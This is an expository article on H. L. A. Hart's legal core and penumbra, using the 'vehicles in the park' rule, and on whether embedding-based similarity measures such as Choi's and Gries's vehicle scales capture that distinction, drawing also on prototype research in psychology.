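# Legal core and penumbra in the geometry of learned representations

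## Hart's distinction and what a geometric counterpart would have to do

In the philosophy of law, the core of a legal rule consists of the cases where there is settled agreement about whether its words apply, and the penumbra consists of the cases where this is unsettled. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) popularized both terms. A neural network represents each word or case as a list of numbers, which can be read as the position of a point in a space. Words or cases that occur in similar contexts tend to end up near one another. Some points form tight groups, while others lie between groups or far from any other point. Whether anything in this arrangement corresponds to the difference between clear and doubtful cases depends on exactly what Hart claimed and what would count as a correspondence.

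### The rule about vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids automobiles, but Hart left open whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly drew his example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether an airplane was a vehicle under a statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

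Hart argues that people could not use general words to regulate conduct unless each word had some standard instance that nobody doubted, so there must be a "core of settled meaning". In 1958 he says little about what settles this meaning, but in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he describes the plain cases as familiar ones that keep recurring in similar contexts and about which there is "general agreement in judgments". Whose agreement counts is a further question. Hart describes penumbral cases as those in which a word is neither obviously applicable nor obviously ruled out. This implies that the core also includes cases where the word is obviously ruled out, such as a sandwich under the park rule's ban on vehicles.

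A penumbral case lacks some features of the standard case or has extra ones. A bicycle has wheels and carries a person, but it has no engine. Hart argues that deduction alone cannot settle such cases. If no vehicles may enter and this is a vehicle, then it may not enter, but logic cannot establish that this is a vehicle, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding. Hart does not think such decisions are arbitrary. An argument that an airplane is not a vehicle for the purpose of a given rule can be sound without being conclusive, and its soundness depends on some conception of what the law ought to be. This "ought" need not be moral, as in Hart's example of a poisoner who reflects that he ought to have given his victim a second dose.

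*The Concept of Law* describes the decision in terms that could suggest measuring a distance. The person deciding asks whether the new case resembles the plain case "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects, much as a lawyer compares a case with a precedent. Hart adds that the standards of relevance and closeness depend on many factors running through the legal system and on the aims that one may attribute to the rule. Someone therefore has to supply a standard for the comparison, whereas a trained network already has a built-in standard for measuring distance.

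Hart calls it formalism when a judge forgets this. His formalist sees that a standard vehicle normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, and then treats these three features as necessary and sufficient in every case. As Hart points out, this judge must ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles and airplanes, whatever the social consequences. A fixed similarity score with a fixed cut-off could repeat the mistake with several hundred features, and the larger number would not by itself make it less of a mistake. In the book, Hart also imagines a world with only a finite number of features, where lawmakers know every way in which they can combine. A rule in that world could settle every case in advance. But actual lawmakers are "men, not gods", Hart says. They do not know all the combinations that the future will bring, and they have not decided what they want for a combination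 until it turns up. A network represents every case as a finite list of numbers and can return an answer for any of them, but its answer for the electric toy car does not show that anybody had settled the question.

The penumbra also changes as cases are decided. *The Concept of Law* says that deciding the case of the toy car makes the rule's original aim more determinate and settles part of what "vehicle" means in that rule. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a proposal for legal AI that checks its own deductions, reports a more radical view from John Horty, who builds formal models of precedent. Horty thinks one can do without a core of meaning. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because it has a motor and reaches speeds dangerous to pedestrians, and has ranked that reason above the fact that people ride mopeds for fun. A later court must then treat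 a motorized scooter as a vehicle if the same danger is present. It may not treat a child's tricycle as one, because only the recreational reason applies. An ambulance involves a reason that no earlier court has weighed, so the court is free to decide either way. If Horty is right, each judgment can change which cases are clear without changing the word "vehicle" or any vector that a model has already learned for it.

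Hart aimed his example at the American legal realists, who he thought generalized from hard appeal cases to the whole of law. This was not quite fair to all of them. Schauer recalls that Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, had already compared the place of litigated cases among disputes to that of "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in normal life. Hardly anyone goes to court over whether a car is a vehicle, so a training set of reported judgments may contain few of the clearest cases and many doubtful ones.

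### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

Several other kinds of uncertainty about words resemble the penumbra, and a network may well have a counterpart for one but not another.

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more separate senses, as "bank" can mean the side of a river or a firm that lends money. The speaker can remove the doubt by saying which sense he meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses this to distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, since stating the intended sense cannot settle a borderline case. It does not settle Hart's case either. "Vehicle" has another sense, in which a film can be a vehicle for its star, but nobody reads the sign at the park gate that way, and it is still unclear whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle.

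Vagueness, in the narrow sense used here, is the lack of a sharp cut-off on a scale. A man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again does not help. People can stipulate a cut-off, such as the 1.835 metres that Shapiro and Roberts (2019) suggest as an example in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. The bicycle is a different kind of case because no single quantity determines whether it is a vehicle. One has to decide which features matter and how much each weighs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this "multidimensional" vagueness, and on that broader usage much of Hart's penumbra would be vagueness. The penumbra would still differ in belonging to a rule rather than a word. A bylaw that lists bicycles among the prohibited vehicles settles the matter for that park but leaves the ordinary word "vehicle" as vague as before.

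Scholars disagree about how different vagueness and ambiguity are. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, holds that they differ in their essential features. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible readings lie close together, as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" do, whereas the animal and baseball senses of "bat" are far apart. This contrast suggests that, in a space of points, an ambiguous word should appear as separate clumps of uses and a vague word as a single region with a soft edge.

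Open texture is the standing possibility that an unforeseen case leaves a term's application undecided, even if the term seemed precise. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, using gold as an example. Chemists can identify gold by its spectrum, so the word seems exact. But if a substance passed every test for gold and also emitted a new kind of radiation, past use of the word would not determine whether to call it gold. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts explain that this is because nobody knows in advance which cases will be undecided. Ben-Yami, however, argues that Waismann is wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness.

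*The Concept of Law* borrows the term "open texture" and extends it to the ordinary borderline cases of legal rules, which has caused some confusion since. Bicycles, for example, were a doubtful case under the rule in 1958, even though they were familiar. Conversely, a rule might have no doubtful cases now and still have open texture, because future inventions could create some.

### Words and cases as points

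A trained model represents a word, a sentence or a case as a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. In a common training method, the model starts with random numbers for each word. It then tries to predict words in a large body of text from the words around them, and adjusts the numbers when it predicts badly. "Car" and "truck" occur in similar contexts, so their numbers become more similar. Each word usually has hundreds of numbers, few of which have a plain meaning such as "has wheels".

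A static embedding gives a word the same vector everywhere, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about fishing as in one about mortgages. Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, works this way. A contextual embedding, the kind that today's large language models compute, gives each occurrence of a word a vector that depends on the surrounding text, so the two uses of "bank" get different vectors. This matters for law because courts judge particular cases. A contextual model can distinguish a bicycle that someone rides through the rose beds from one that a child wheels along the path, while a static model has only one point for "bicycle". Legal scholars have nonetheless used static embeddings to study Hart's own word, "vehicle". *Corpus-linguistic approaches to lexical statutory meaning* (Gries, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) used them to estimate the degree to which various things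 count as vehicles.

The usual score of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The top line is the dot product, which is found by multiplying each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adding up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

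Suppose an invented model has only two numbers per word, with "vehicle" at (4, 3), "automobile" at (12, 5) and "bicycle" at (0, 5). For "vehicle" and "automobile", the dot product is 4 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 63 and the lengths are 5 and 13, so the cosine is 63/65, or about 0.97. For "vehicle" and "bicycle", the dot product is 15 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 15/25 = 0.60. "Automobile" is therefore closer to "vehicle" by cosine, but "bicycle" is closer by straight-line distance, at about 4.5 units against 8.2. The order changes because straight-line distance is affected by the lengths of the vectors, which cosine ignores. Anyone who reports that a case is "close" to the core has therefore chosen between such measures.

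Under any formula, the score is also limited because it reflects how similarly words are used, so "driver" or "traffic" may score high with "vehicle" although neither is a vehicle.

The three main candidates for a geometric counterpart to core and penumbra are closeness to a cluster's centre, margin and density. Measured by closeness, a case is more of a core case the nearer its point is to the average of the clear instances. Margin is a case's distance from the decision boundary, where a classifier's answer changes from yes to no. Core cases would be far from the boundary and penumbral cases near it. Density is how closely packed the training examples are around a point, and it would be high in the core and low in the penumbra.

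The sandwich causes some difficulty for closeness, because it lies far from the centre of the vehicles yet is a clear case of a non-vehicle. For closeness to work, the penumbra has to be a band at middle distances, and someone must say where the band begins and ends. Margin works better, since a case can be far from the boundary on either side.

### Five tests

The five tests below are for judging whether any of these quantities counts as a counterpart to Hart's distinction. They are this reference's own attempt to capture what the distinction would require of embeddings, which Hart never wrote about.

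1. *Order*: the score rises with human agreement that the rule applies.
2. *Boundary*: the geometry itself, and not a cut-off that the analyst picks, separates core from penumbra.
3. *Unfamiliarity*: the score tells an unclear case apart from a merely unfamiliar one.
4. *Context*: the score changes when the rule's wording or purpose changes the human answer.
5. *Use*: the model's decisions depend on the geometric quantity.

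The weakest requirement is that the scores preserve order. If nearly everyone says that the rule covers automobiles, about half say that it covers bicycles and nobody says that it covers sandwiches, the scores should follow the same order. An unsigned margin can fail even this requirement, because an automobile and a sandwich may lie equally far from the boundary on opposite sides. The analyst therefore has to count distances on the "no" side as negative.

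The boundary test is much harder to pass. In the invented model, any cut-off between 0.60 and 0.97 puts the automobile in the core and the bicycle outside it, and the two numbers give no reason to prefer 0.70 to 0.90. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point about trained classifiers. Even with only two classes, membership depends on a probability threshold, and the choice of threshold depends partly on what the user stands to gain or lose. It would be unfair to require a sharp line, since Hart draws none between core and penumbra, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "borderline case" normally has borderline cases of its own. A gradual boundary would pass, provided its location came from the arrangement of the points, for instance from a gap between two groups.

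How familiar a thing is doesn't settle whether a rule clearly covers it. Few people have seen a three-wheeled car of a make that vanished in the 1950s, but anyone shown one would say that the park rule covers it. Bicycles are familiar, but people can doubt whether the rule covers them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two warning signs that a classifier can show. Two classes may receive nearly equal scores, or even the most probable class may have a very low probability, as if the new example belonged to none of them. The encyclopedia links the second sign to Waismann's open texture. A classifier that answers a yes-or-no question can't show the second sign, because its two probabilities must add up to one and the larger is always at least one half. It may even give a confident yes for something unlike anything in its training data.

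In the context test, the sign at the gate changes to "no motor vehicles". The bicycle, previously a doubtful case, is now plainly allowed. A score computed only from the static vectors for "vehicle" and "bicycle" stays the same, since neither vector has changed. A rule's purpose can also affect whether a case is clear or doubtful, as Lon Fuller argued against Hart with the example of a military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount in the park as a war memorial.

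The use test checks whether the model relies on a distance when it produces an answer. A researcher can compute many distances inside a network that play no part in its answers. To find out whether one of them does, the researcher has to shift the internal representation of a case toward the boundary, change as little else as possible, and see whether the answer changes. A distance that tracked human doubt but failed this test could still help a lawyer find cases that need a second look, but it would not show that the model itself treats clear and doubtful cases differently.

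## Word similarity as a measure of clear and unclear cases: the vehicle experiments

Legal scholars have already applied something like the order test to Hart's word "vehicle". In the most direct attempt, *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text* (2024), Jonathan Choi measured how close other words lie to "vehicle" in a trained model, then used the resulting scale to judge how clear the wording was in real disputes.

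American judges often ask whether a text is clear before they decide what else they may consult. If a contract is unclear, they may admit evidence from outside it, and if a statute is unclear, they may look at its legislative history. Choi points out that a judge can find a text unclear for two reasons. She may lack information about how people use the words, in which case more data would help. Or the text may be indeterminate, so that even complete information about usage would not give her an answer. Hart's bicycle is a case of indeterminacy, because the people applying the rule already know enough about bicycles and English.

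### The vehicle scale

Choi treats the legal question "is an x a y?" as a question about how similar two words are in meaning, and he measures the similarity by the cosine between their static embeddings. For "vehicle" he obtained these scores, among others:

| Word | Cosine similarity to "vehicle" |
|---|---|
| car | 0.794 |
| truck | 0.688 |
| helicopter | 0.654 |
| automobile | 0.648 |
| airplane | 0.624 |
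| canoe | 0.199 |
| crutches | 0.095 |

The order looks sensible at first sight, and Choi invites readers to check it against their own intuitions. He also compared it with a survey by the law professor Kevin Tobia, in which 97% of respondents said a truck is a vehicle and 45% said a canoe is. Across fourteen things, the correlation between the survey's ranking and the ranking by cosine was 0.857, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the cosine scores reflect large differences in human agreement, such as that between a truck and a canoe.

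The similarity scores are much less convincing when the differences between them are small. The automobile is Hart's plain case and the airplane is one of his doubtful ones, yet their scores differ by only 0.024. The helicopter, which is surely no clearer a case than the airplane, scores slightly higher than the automobile. Meanwhile, "car" and "automobile" name the same thing but differ by 0.146, six times as much as the automobile and the airplane. This difference presumably reflects the kinds of text in which people choose the longer word, since it cannot concern what counts as a vehicle. If swapping synonyms can change the score by 0.146, a difference of 0.024 is very weak evidence about the law. In *Algorithmic Interpretation*, a reply to Choi, Tobia (2024) adds that the scores come without any measure of uncertainty, so the helicopter's lead over the automobile may not be statistically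 significant.

The canoe causes a different problem. People split 45% to 55% on whether it is a vehicle, so it is about as doubtful as a case can be. But its score is only 0.104 above that of crutches and 0.425 below that of the airplane, so anyone who read the scale without the survey would probably take the canoe for a clear non-vehicle. The correlation doesn't reveal this because it compares only the order of the items, and a boundary between clear and doubtful cases depends on the distances between them.

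### Three real disputes

Choi uses the vehicle scale as a benchmark for other words. When a court has to decide whether some x is a y, he computes the similarity of the two words and finds where it falls on the vehicle scale. In an earlier working paper, *Computational Corpus Linguistics* (2022), Choi puts the result in Hart's terms. Most of the real cases he examined are closer to asking whether a bicycle is a vehicle than to asking whether a car is. In the 2024 article, he says real cases generally fall within a "zone of indeterminacy".

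In one of Choi's cases, *Chisom v. Roemer* (1991), the Supreme Court held that elected judges are "representatives" under the Voting Rights Act. Choi found no decisive answer in the similarity of the two words. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Court held that a tomato is a vegetable, not a fruit, for tariff purposes. Choi compared "tomato" with both words and found the result too close to call. He also considered a 2022 case in which a federal court in Florida struck down the mask requirement on public transport, partly because it read "sanitation" in a 1944 statute as active cleaning rather than keeping things clean. His comparison did not clearly favour either sense.

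The tomato result has some independent support. The Court in *Nix* had suggested that it would follow the produce trade's special meaning if there was one. Gales, Solan and Tobia (2025) therefore collected trade sources from the 19th century and found that some writers called the tomato a vegetable, some called it a fruit, and a few called it both. This additional evidence about usage left the question as open as before, which is what one would expect if the word was indeterminate.

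A near tie between two cosines does not by itself show indeterminacy. A model also produces inaccurate vectors for words that its training text seldom contains, and two inaccurate vectors can easily lead to a tie. Choi began by distinguishing lack of information from indeterminacy, but a judge cannot tell from a single score which of them she faces. The problem is more pressing because he found that the similarity of the same two words varies substantially from one large and reputable corpus (collection of text) to another. He infers that the meaning of words varies between corpora, which is plausible. Nyarko and Sanga have used embeddings for the related task of measuring how far groups of people disagree about a word. But some of the variation Choi found may also be noise from the training. An analyst could estimate how much by training the model many times on random samples of the same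 corpus. If the scores for "fruit" and "vegetable" stayed close together in every run, the case for indeterminacy would be much stronger.

Choi concludes that most real-world cases are textually indeterminate, and that text alone should therefore rarely decide a case in court. Tobia replies that Choi studied only a few real-world cases, and that an unclear word does not make an unclear statute. The law in the mask case authorized "other measures" as well as sanitation, so whether it allowed the order might not depend on which sense of "sanitation" applies. Litigated disputes are also untypical, as Llewellyn pointed out, and Hart would have expected most cases that reach the Supreme Court to be unclear, like the bicycle. Choi's result fits Hart's account of the courts, but it doesn't show how large the penumbra is in ordinary life.

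The zone of indeterminacy also needs limits. If it is a continuous range of scores that includes both the airplane (0.624) and the helicopter (0.654), it must include the automobile (0.648) too. No choice of limits can therefore make both aircraft doubtful and keep Hart's plain case clear. Choi accepts that reasonable interpreters could disagree about the dividing line, and he sees this as a reason not to rely too heavily on ordinary meaning. But Hart claimed that people agree about the automobile, whatever they think about the bicycle. A scale does not capture this part of his distinction if it makes the automobile's status depend on a debatable line.

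### Tobia's counterexamples

A benchmark built on "vehicle" is useful for other words only if a given score means roughly the same for all of them. Tobia tested this with a free online calculator, using a model trained on the English Wikipedia, which is one of the corpora that Choi examined. For vehicles he got the expected order, with "car" at 0.669 and "airplane" at 0.585. Other categories did not go so well:

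| Category | Scores |
|---|---|
| animal | dog 0.607, bear 0.372 |
| cutlery | knife 0.472, fork 0.281 |
| furniture | bookcase 0.539, couch 0.276 |
| color | magenta 0.452, blue 0.382, turquoise 0.319, red 0.286 |

A dog and a bear are both clear cases of an animal, and red and magenta are both clear cases of a color, so a score that measured clarity should put all four close together and near the top. But the scores for the dog and the bear differ by 0.235, nearly three times the difference between the car and the airplane in the same model. The airplane is also closer to "vehicle" than any of the four colors is to "color". A cut-off that left the airplane in doubt, such as 0.6, would also leave the bear, the knife, the couch and red in doubt.

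The likely causes lie in how the model obtains its vectors. "Bear" and "fork" are also verbs, and a static embedding represents all uses of a word by one point. People use "red" in many contexts, whereas "magenta" mostly comes up in discussions of color. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, found a related bias in BERT, an early contextual model. Compared with human judgments, cosine understated the similarity of frequent words, even after they controlled for words with several senses. They studied a different type of model, so this only suggests what may have happened to "red", but it also suggests that contextual embeddings would not automatically remove the problem.

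Cosine is also symmetric, so it gives the same number for "is a car a vehicle?" and "is a vehicle a car?", although the answer is yes to the first and "not necessarily" to the second. In *Rethinking Word Similarity*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) list this symmetry among cosine's defects, along with its inability to handle context and multiple senses. They propose measuring how readily a classifier confuses one word with another instead.

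Choi anticipated some of these problems and recommends caution in applying the method beyond pairs such as "car" and "vehicle", where the first word names a kind of the second (linguists call these hyponym and hypernym). But this restriction does not rule out Tobia's counterexamples, since dogs are a kind of animal and red is a kind of color. Taken strictly, it also makes the method circular, because a court would have to decide whether a bicycle is a kind of vehicle before it could use the method to answer that same question. On a looser reading, the restriction only requires a question of the form "is an x a y?". That would cover the judge and the representative, but it fits the mask case badly, because the court there had to choose between two senses of a single word.

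Tobia's last objection is to Choi's hope that embeddings might one day give objective answers to legal problems. Choi also listed the decisions a judge would have to make: which corpus and embedding model to use, which words to enter, which comparisons to draw and where to put the cut-off. Tobia thinks this much freedom undermines the hope unless the judge commits to a precise procedure in advance. On the vehicle scale, for example, a lawyer who wants to keep helicopters out of the rule can report that "helicopter" scores 0.140 lower than "car", while her opponent can report that it scores slightly higher than "automobile". Committing to a procedure before anyone sees the scores would prevent such selective comparison, but it would not ensure that the chosen cut-off was the right one.

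An analyst could instead set the cut-off by surveying people about many things and finding the similarity score at which they begin to disagree. For "vehicle", the cut-off would be somewhere near the canoe's 0.199, which would make the airplane a clear vehicle. But Tobia's results suggest that "color" and "furniture" would each need their own cut-off, and so their own survey. After enough surveys, the analyst would know from the responses which cases are clear and would have little need of the vectors.

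Neither scholar thinks that judges should use these scores now. Tobia still finds them useful for criticizing textualism, the view that judges should give a statute the meaning it would convey to an ordinary reader. If reputable corpora yield different scores for the same word, then judges who claim to have found its one ordinary meaning need to justify that claim. Choi has not found that asking a chatbot is safer. Choi (2026) reports that the judgments of large language models depend heavily on the phrasing of the prompt, how the output is processed and which model is used, and that the frontier models he tested did not assess ordinary meaning accurately. These findings concern the models' answers, not the distances between their internal vectors.

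### Gries's method: features instead of the word itself

Gries and colleagues listed the fifty words closest to "vehicle" and "vehicles" in a large model of web text. The list included words that are merely related to vehicles, such as "driving", "parked", "mileage" and "dealership", so they proposed comparing a word with the typical features of vehicles. The idea comes from prototype theory, a psychological account of categories in which a feature counts for more the better it separates members from non-members. Having a beak, for example, is an excellent sign that something is a bird.

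Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, gives a revised version of the method. It works as follows:

1. He takes a ready-made set of static embeddings for 2.2 million word forms, trained on 840 billion words from the web. Each embedding has 300 numbers. He averages the vectors of "vehicle", "vehicles" and their capitalized forms.
2. He makes a vector for each feature by averaging the vectors of words that suggest it. "Motor" and "engine", for instance, go into the motor feature. The others are enclosed space, operability, transport and "mobility device". He adds courage, which should be irrelevant, as a check.
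3. He weights each feature by its cosine similarity to "vehicle", and raises all the weights by the same small amount so that none is negative. Enclosed space gets 0.554, transport 0.524, motor 0.523, operability 0.426, mobility device 0.373 and courage 0.010.
4. He makes a vector for each candidate, such as "car" or "table", and computes its cosine similarity to every feature.
5. He takes the weighted mean of these similarities as the candidate's "vehicleness".

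If x is the candidate, f₁ to f₆ are the features and w₁ to w₆ are their weights, the score is

V(x) = [w₁ cos(x, f₁) + … + w₆ cos(x, f₆)] / (w₁ + … + w₆).

For "car", the numerator is about 1.218 and the denominator 2.410, so the score is 0.506. The 2024 version had a somewhat different list of features, which included wheels and use on roads, and it used an unweighted average for words already in the model.

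Like Choi's method, Gries's weighted mean ranks words by their cosine similarity to a single vector, but it replaces the vector for "vehicle" with a composite of six features. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so averaging a candidate's cosines with the six features gives the same result as averaging the scaled feature vectors first and then taking one dot product. From Hart's point of view, the method has the advantage that no feature is strictly necessary, so it avoids the mistake of Hart's formalist. But the result is still a single number per word, and someone has to decide which numbers are high enough.

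Gries scored eighteen candidates, some of which he chose as obvious non-vehicles. The last column shows how far each score lies above the next one down:

| Candidate | Vehicleness | Gap to the next |
|---|---|---|
| car | 0.506 | 0.001 |
| truck | 0.504 | 0.060 |
| boat | 0.444 | 0.003 |
| plane | 0.441 | 0.035 |
| bus | 0.406 | 0.023 |
| bike | 0.384 | 0.027 |
| wheelchair | 0.357 | 0.006 |
| scooter | 0.351 | 0.031 |
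| motorbike | 0.320 | 0.016 |
| yacht | 0.304 | 0.002 |
| forklift | 0.302 | 0.013 |
| rocket | 0.289 | 0.031 |
| table | 0.257 | 0.003 |
| cage | 0.255 | 0.039 |
| attack | 0.216 | 0.007 |
| glove | 0.209 | 0.054 |
| pants | 0.155 | 0.090 |
| roach | 0.065 | – |

He finds the result encouraging because everything from the car to the forklift is at least a reasonable candidate for a vehicle and nothing from the table down is. He does not mention the rocket in either group. The gap between the lowest vehicle and the highest non-vehicle is 0.031 if the rocket counts as a vehicle and 0.013 if it does not.

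The gap of 0.031 doesn't stand out as the edge of the category. The scooter is just as far above the motorbike, and five other gaps are larger. An analyst who didn't know English and split the list at its largest gap would separate only the roach from the other seventeen candidates, which include pants. The largest gap among the vehicles is the 0.060 below the truck, and treating it as the edge of the core is the reading most favourable to the method. That core would exclude the doubtful boats and planes, but also the bus, which scores below both the boat and the plane in the 2026 list. Few people would doubt that the park rule forbids buses. The reading does fit the six words that Gries and colleagues scored in 2024, which did not include a bus. In that list the car (0.570) and the truck (0.546) score highest, and the largest gap separates them from the airplane (0.388).

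The method does a little better on the order test. It puts cars and trucks at the top and gloves and pants near the bottom, as nearly everyone would. In between, the order is often odd. The wheelchair outranks the motorbike, although a park keeper who admitted the motorbike but not the wheelchair would badly misapply the rule. This may be partly because wheelchairs are often called "mobility devices", which raises their score on the feature meant to capture movement. The bike also outranks the motorbike, perhaps because people call both bikes. Gries judged the order by what a reasonable average person would probably say and did not compare these scores with a survey, so they have no figure comparable to Choi's 0.857.

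On single features, the table scores slightly higher than the forklift for operability (0.278 against 0.274) and for being a mobility device (0.259 against 0.244), and only just lower for enclosed space. About nine tenths of the forklift's overall lead comes from the motor feature alone. A person comparing the two objects would notice that only the forklift can be driven. The cosine instead measures how similarly people use "table" and words like "operable" and "driver". Breaking the category down into features therefore moves the problem of relatedness from the word "vehicle" to the words for its features.

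### The Segway of the 1950s

Courts sometimes have to apply an old rule to something that did not exist when the rule was written. Gries and colleagues asked how far a Segway would have counted as a vehicle in the English of the 1950s. The Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, reached the market decades after Hart's article. They trained a model on American texts from the 1950s. Since those texts never mention Segways, the model had no vector for the word, so the researchers entered the Segway's features by hand. They gave it a 1 for wheels, an engine, a steering wheel, carrying people or goods, and use on roads, and a 0 for an internal combustion engine. They rated the other candidates the same way, and the 1950s model supplied only the feature weights.

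The car and the truck scored 0.367, the Segway 0.308, the airplane 0.259 and the forklift 0.230. The table and the glove necessarily scored zero, because the researchers had given them a 0 for every feature. The Segway scored higher than the airplane only because of its rating for use on roads, the one feature on which the two were rated differently.

When Gries repeated the exercise in 2026, he used his new list of features, which leaves out use on roads. The plane now tied with the car and the truck at 0.995, ahead of the forklift at 0.951 and the Segway at 0.922. The Segway fell behind the plane because he had given it 0.67 for enclosed space and the plane 1. The Segway therefore ranks above the plane on one list and below it on the other, and in both cases a single hand-entered value decides the order. This weakens a claim from 2024 that nobody can game the method because the data will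 give a useless feature a low weight. That holds for a useless feature such as courage, but use on roads is relevant to vehicles, and a lawyer could help her client considerably by including it or leaving it out.

The Segway scores of 2026 do have the kind of gap that the boundary test looks for. The lowest-scoring vehicle gets 0.922, and the next candidate, the table, gets 0.121. But Gries created this gap by rating nearly all the vehicles' features at 1 and most of the table's at 0. He calls entering values by intuition much too simple and does it only to demonstrate the procedure. He suggests that in a real case the values could come from a statute, a survey or a precedent. If a court had held that a vehicle must travel on land, as the Supreme Court did in *McBoyle*, the analyst could add that as a feature and give the plane a 0. This would at least make explicit the standard of comparison,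 which Hart thought the person deciding always has to supply. The separation between clear and doubtful cases would then come from the court's ruling, and the embeddings would only determine how much each feature counts.

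## Typical examples and category membership

Ranking things by their closeness to "vehicle" makes sense only if the category has something like a centre and membership becomes less clear with distance from it. Psychologists have tested this idea on people since the 1970s. Their results depend on the difference between typicality, which is how good an example of a category something is, and membership, which is whether it belongs to the category at all. A penguin is a poor example of a bird but still a bird. If the core of a rule is what lies near a cluster's centre, then the law's clear cases should be the typical ones.

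### Prototypes and thresholds

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that everyday categories are based on features that tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers usually also have wings and fly, so people group them as birds. The centre of the group is the prototype, an idealized member with all of these features. A creature counts as a bird if it is similar enough to the prototype, and no single feature is required.

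"Similar enough" requires a cut-off. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, describes a model with three parts: a set of weighted features that make up the prototype, a way of measuring how similar a thing is to it, and a threshold that the similarity must reach. People may set the threshold at different levels, and one person may set it differently on different days. If these levels follow a bell curve, the probability that someone says yes to a thing x is

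P(yes) = Φ((s(x) − t) / σ),

where s(x) is the similarity of x to the prototype, t is the average threshold and σ measures how much the threshold varies. Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given value. Nearly everyone says yes to things well above the threshold and no to things well below it, and opinions divide in between.

This comes close to Hart's picture. In later work, Hampton writes that people agree about the centre of such a cluster but may disagree about its boundary. In the model, doubtful cases also fall in a band around the threshold, with the automobile well above it and the sandwich well below.

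McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, looked for such a band. They gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first thing belonged to the category named by the second. The students judged all the pairs again some weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category on a ten-point scale. The first group agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about things of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers about them between sessions. A textbook chapter, *5.2 Nature of Categories*, reports that people changed up to 22% of their answers for borderline items, such as whether an olive is a fruit.

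A student who says yes in one session and no in the next probably has no firm definition of furniture that settles the matter. Disagreement between students wouldn't show this, because half of them might have had one firm definition and half another. Hart's bicycle is doubtful in much the same way as the items on which students changed their answers, since a single careful judge could be drawn to both answers.

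### Similar things that do not belong

On the threshold model, if one thing is more typical of a category than another, it cannot be less likely to belong to it. Lance Rips (1989) set out to find exceptions. In his first experiment, as Hampton describes it, Rips asked people to imagine a round object with a diameter halfway between those of the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Quarters are all about the same size, while pizzas vary widely. One group decided whether the object was a quarter or a pizza, another which it was more similar to, and a third which it was more typical of. Over a series of such pairs, 63% placed the object in the variable category (here, pizza), but 69% judged it more similar to the fixed one (the quarter). Typicality judgments split almost evenly, with 54% for the fixed category.

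Hampton replies that each category may have its own threshold. Something must be extremely similar to the prototype to be a quarter but only loosely similar to be a pizza, so the object can be more similar to a quarter and still not qualify as one. He also cites Smith and Sloman (1994), who found the split between similarity and category judgments only when participants thought aloud. But separate thresholds do not explain the results of a second experiment by Rips, in which a creature that looks like a bird comes to look like an insect. The experiment used two stories that differed only in the cause of the change. When hazardous chemicals caused it, people judged the creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When it was a normal stage of growth, they judged the creature's earlier form more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect.

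This evidence has weaknesses too. Each participant answered all the questions about a story together, and may have felt expected to give different answers to different questions. People also do not always put origin before appearance. When Hampton described an animal born to two zebras that, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse, only a third of his participants said it was really a zebra.

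In law, an object's origin often determines whether it belongs to a category, regardless of its appearance. A good counterfeit quarter may look more like the standard quarter than a genuine one flattened by a train, but it is still clearly a counterfeit because the mint did not make it. It is close to the centre of the category in appearance but is clearly not a member.

By contrast, few people asked for an example of a vehicle would think of a hearse, a street sweeper or a steamroller, but a park keeper would not hesitate to apply the rule to any of them. Distance from the centre therefore does not by itself determine whether a case falls in the core or the penumbra.

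The hearse refutes the simple proposal that the core consists of the most typical cases. A judge who followed that proposal would have to treat a hearse as more doubtful than a car, although the rule applies to both without question. The hearse does not refute the threshold model, because an untypical vehicle can still be well above a low threshold. To refute that model, we would need something more typical than the hearse and also more doubtful. The bicycle may be an example, because people see bicycles every day, but we would need a survey to confirm this.

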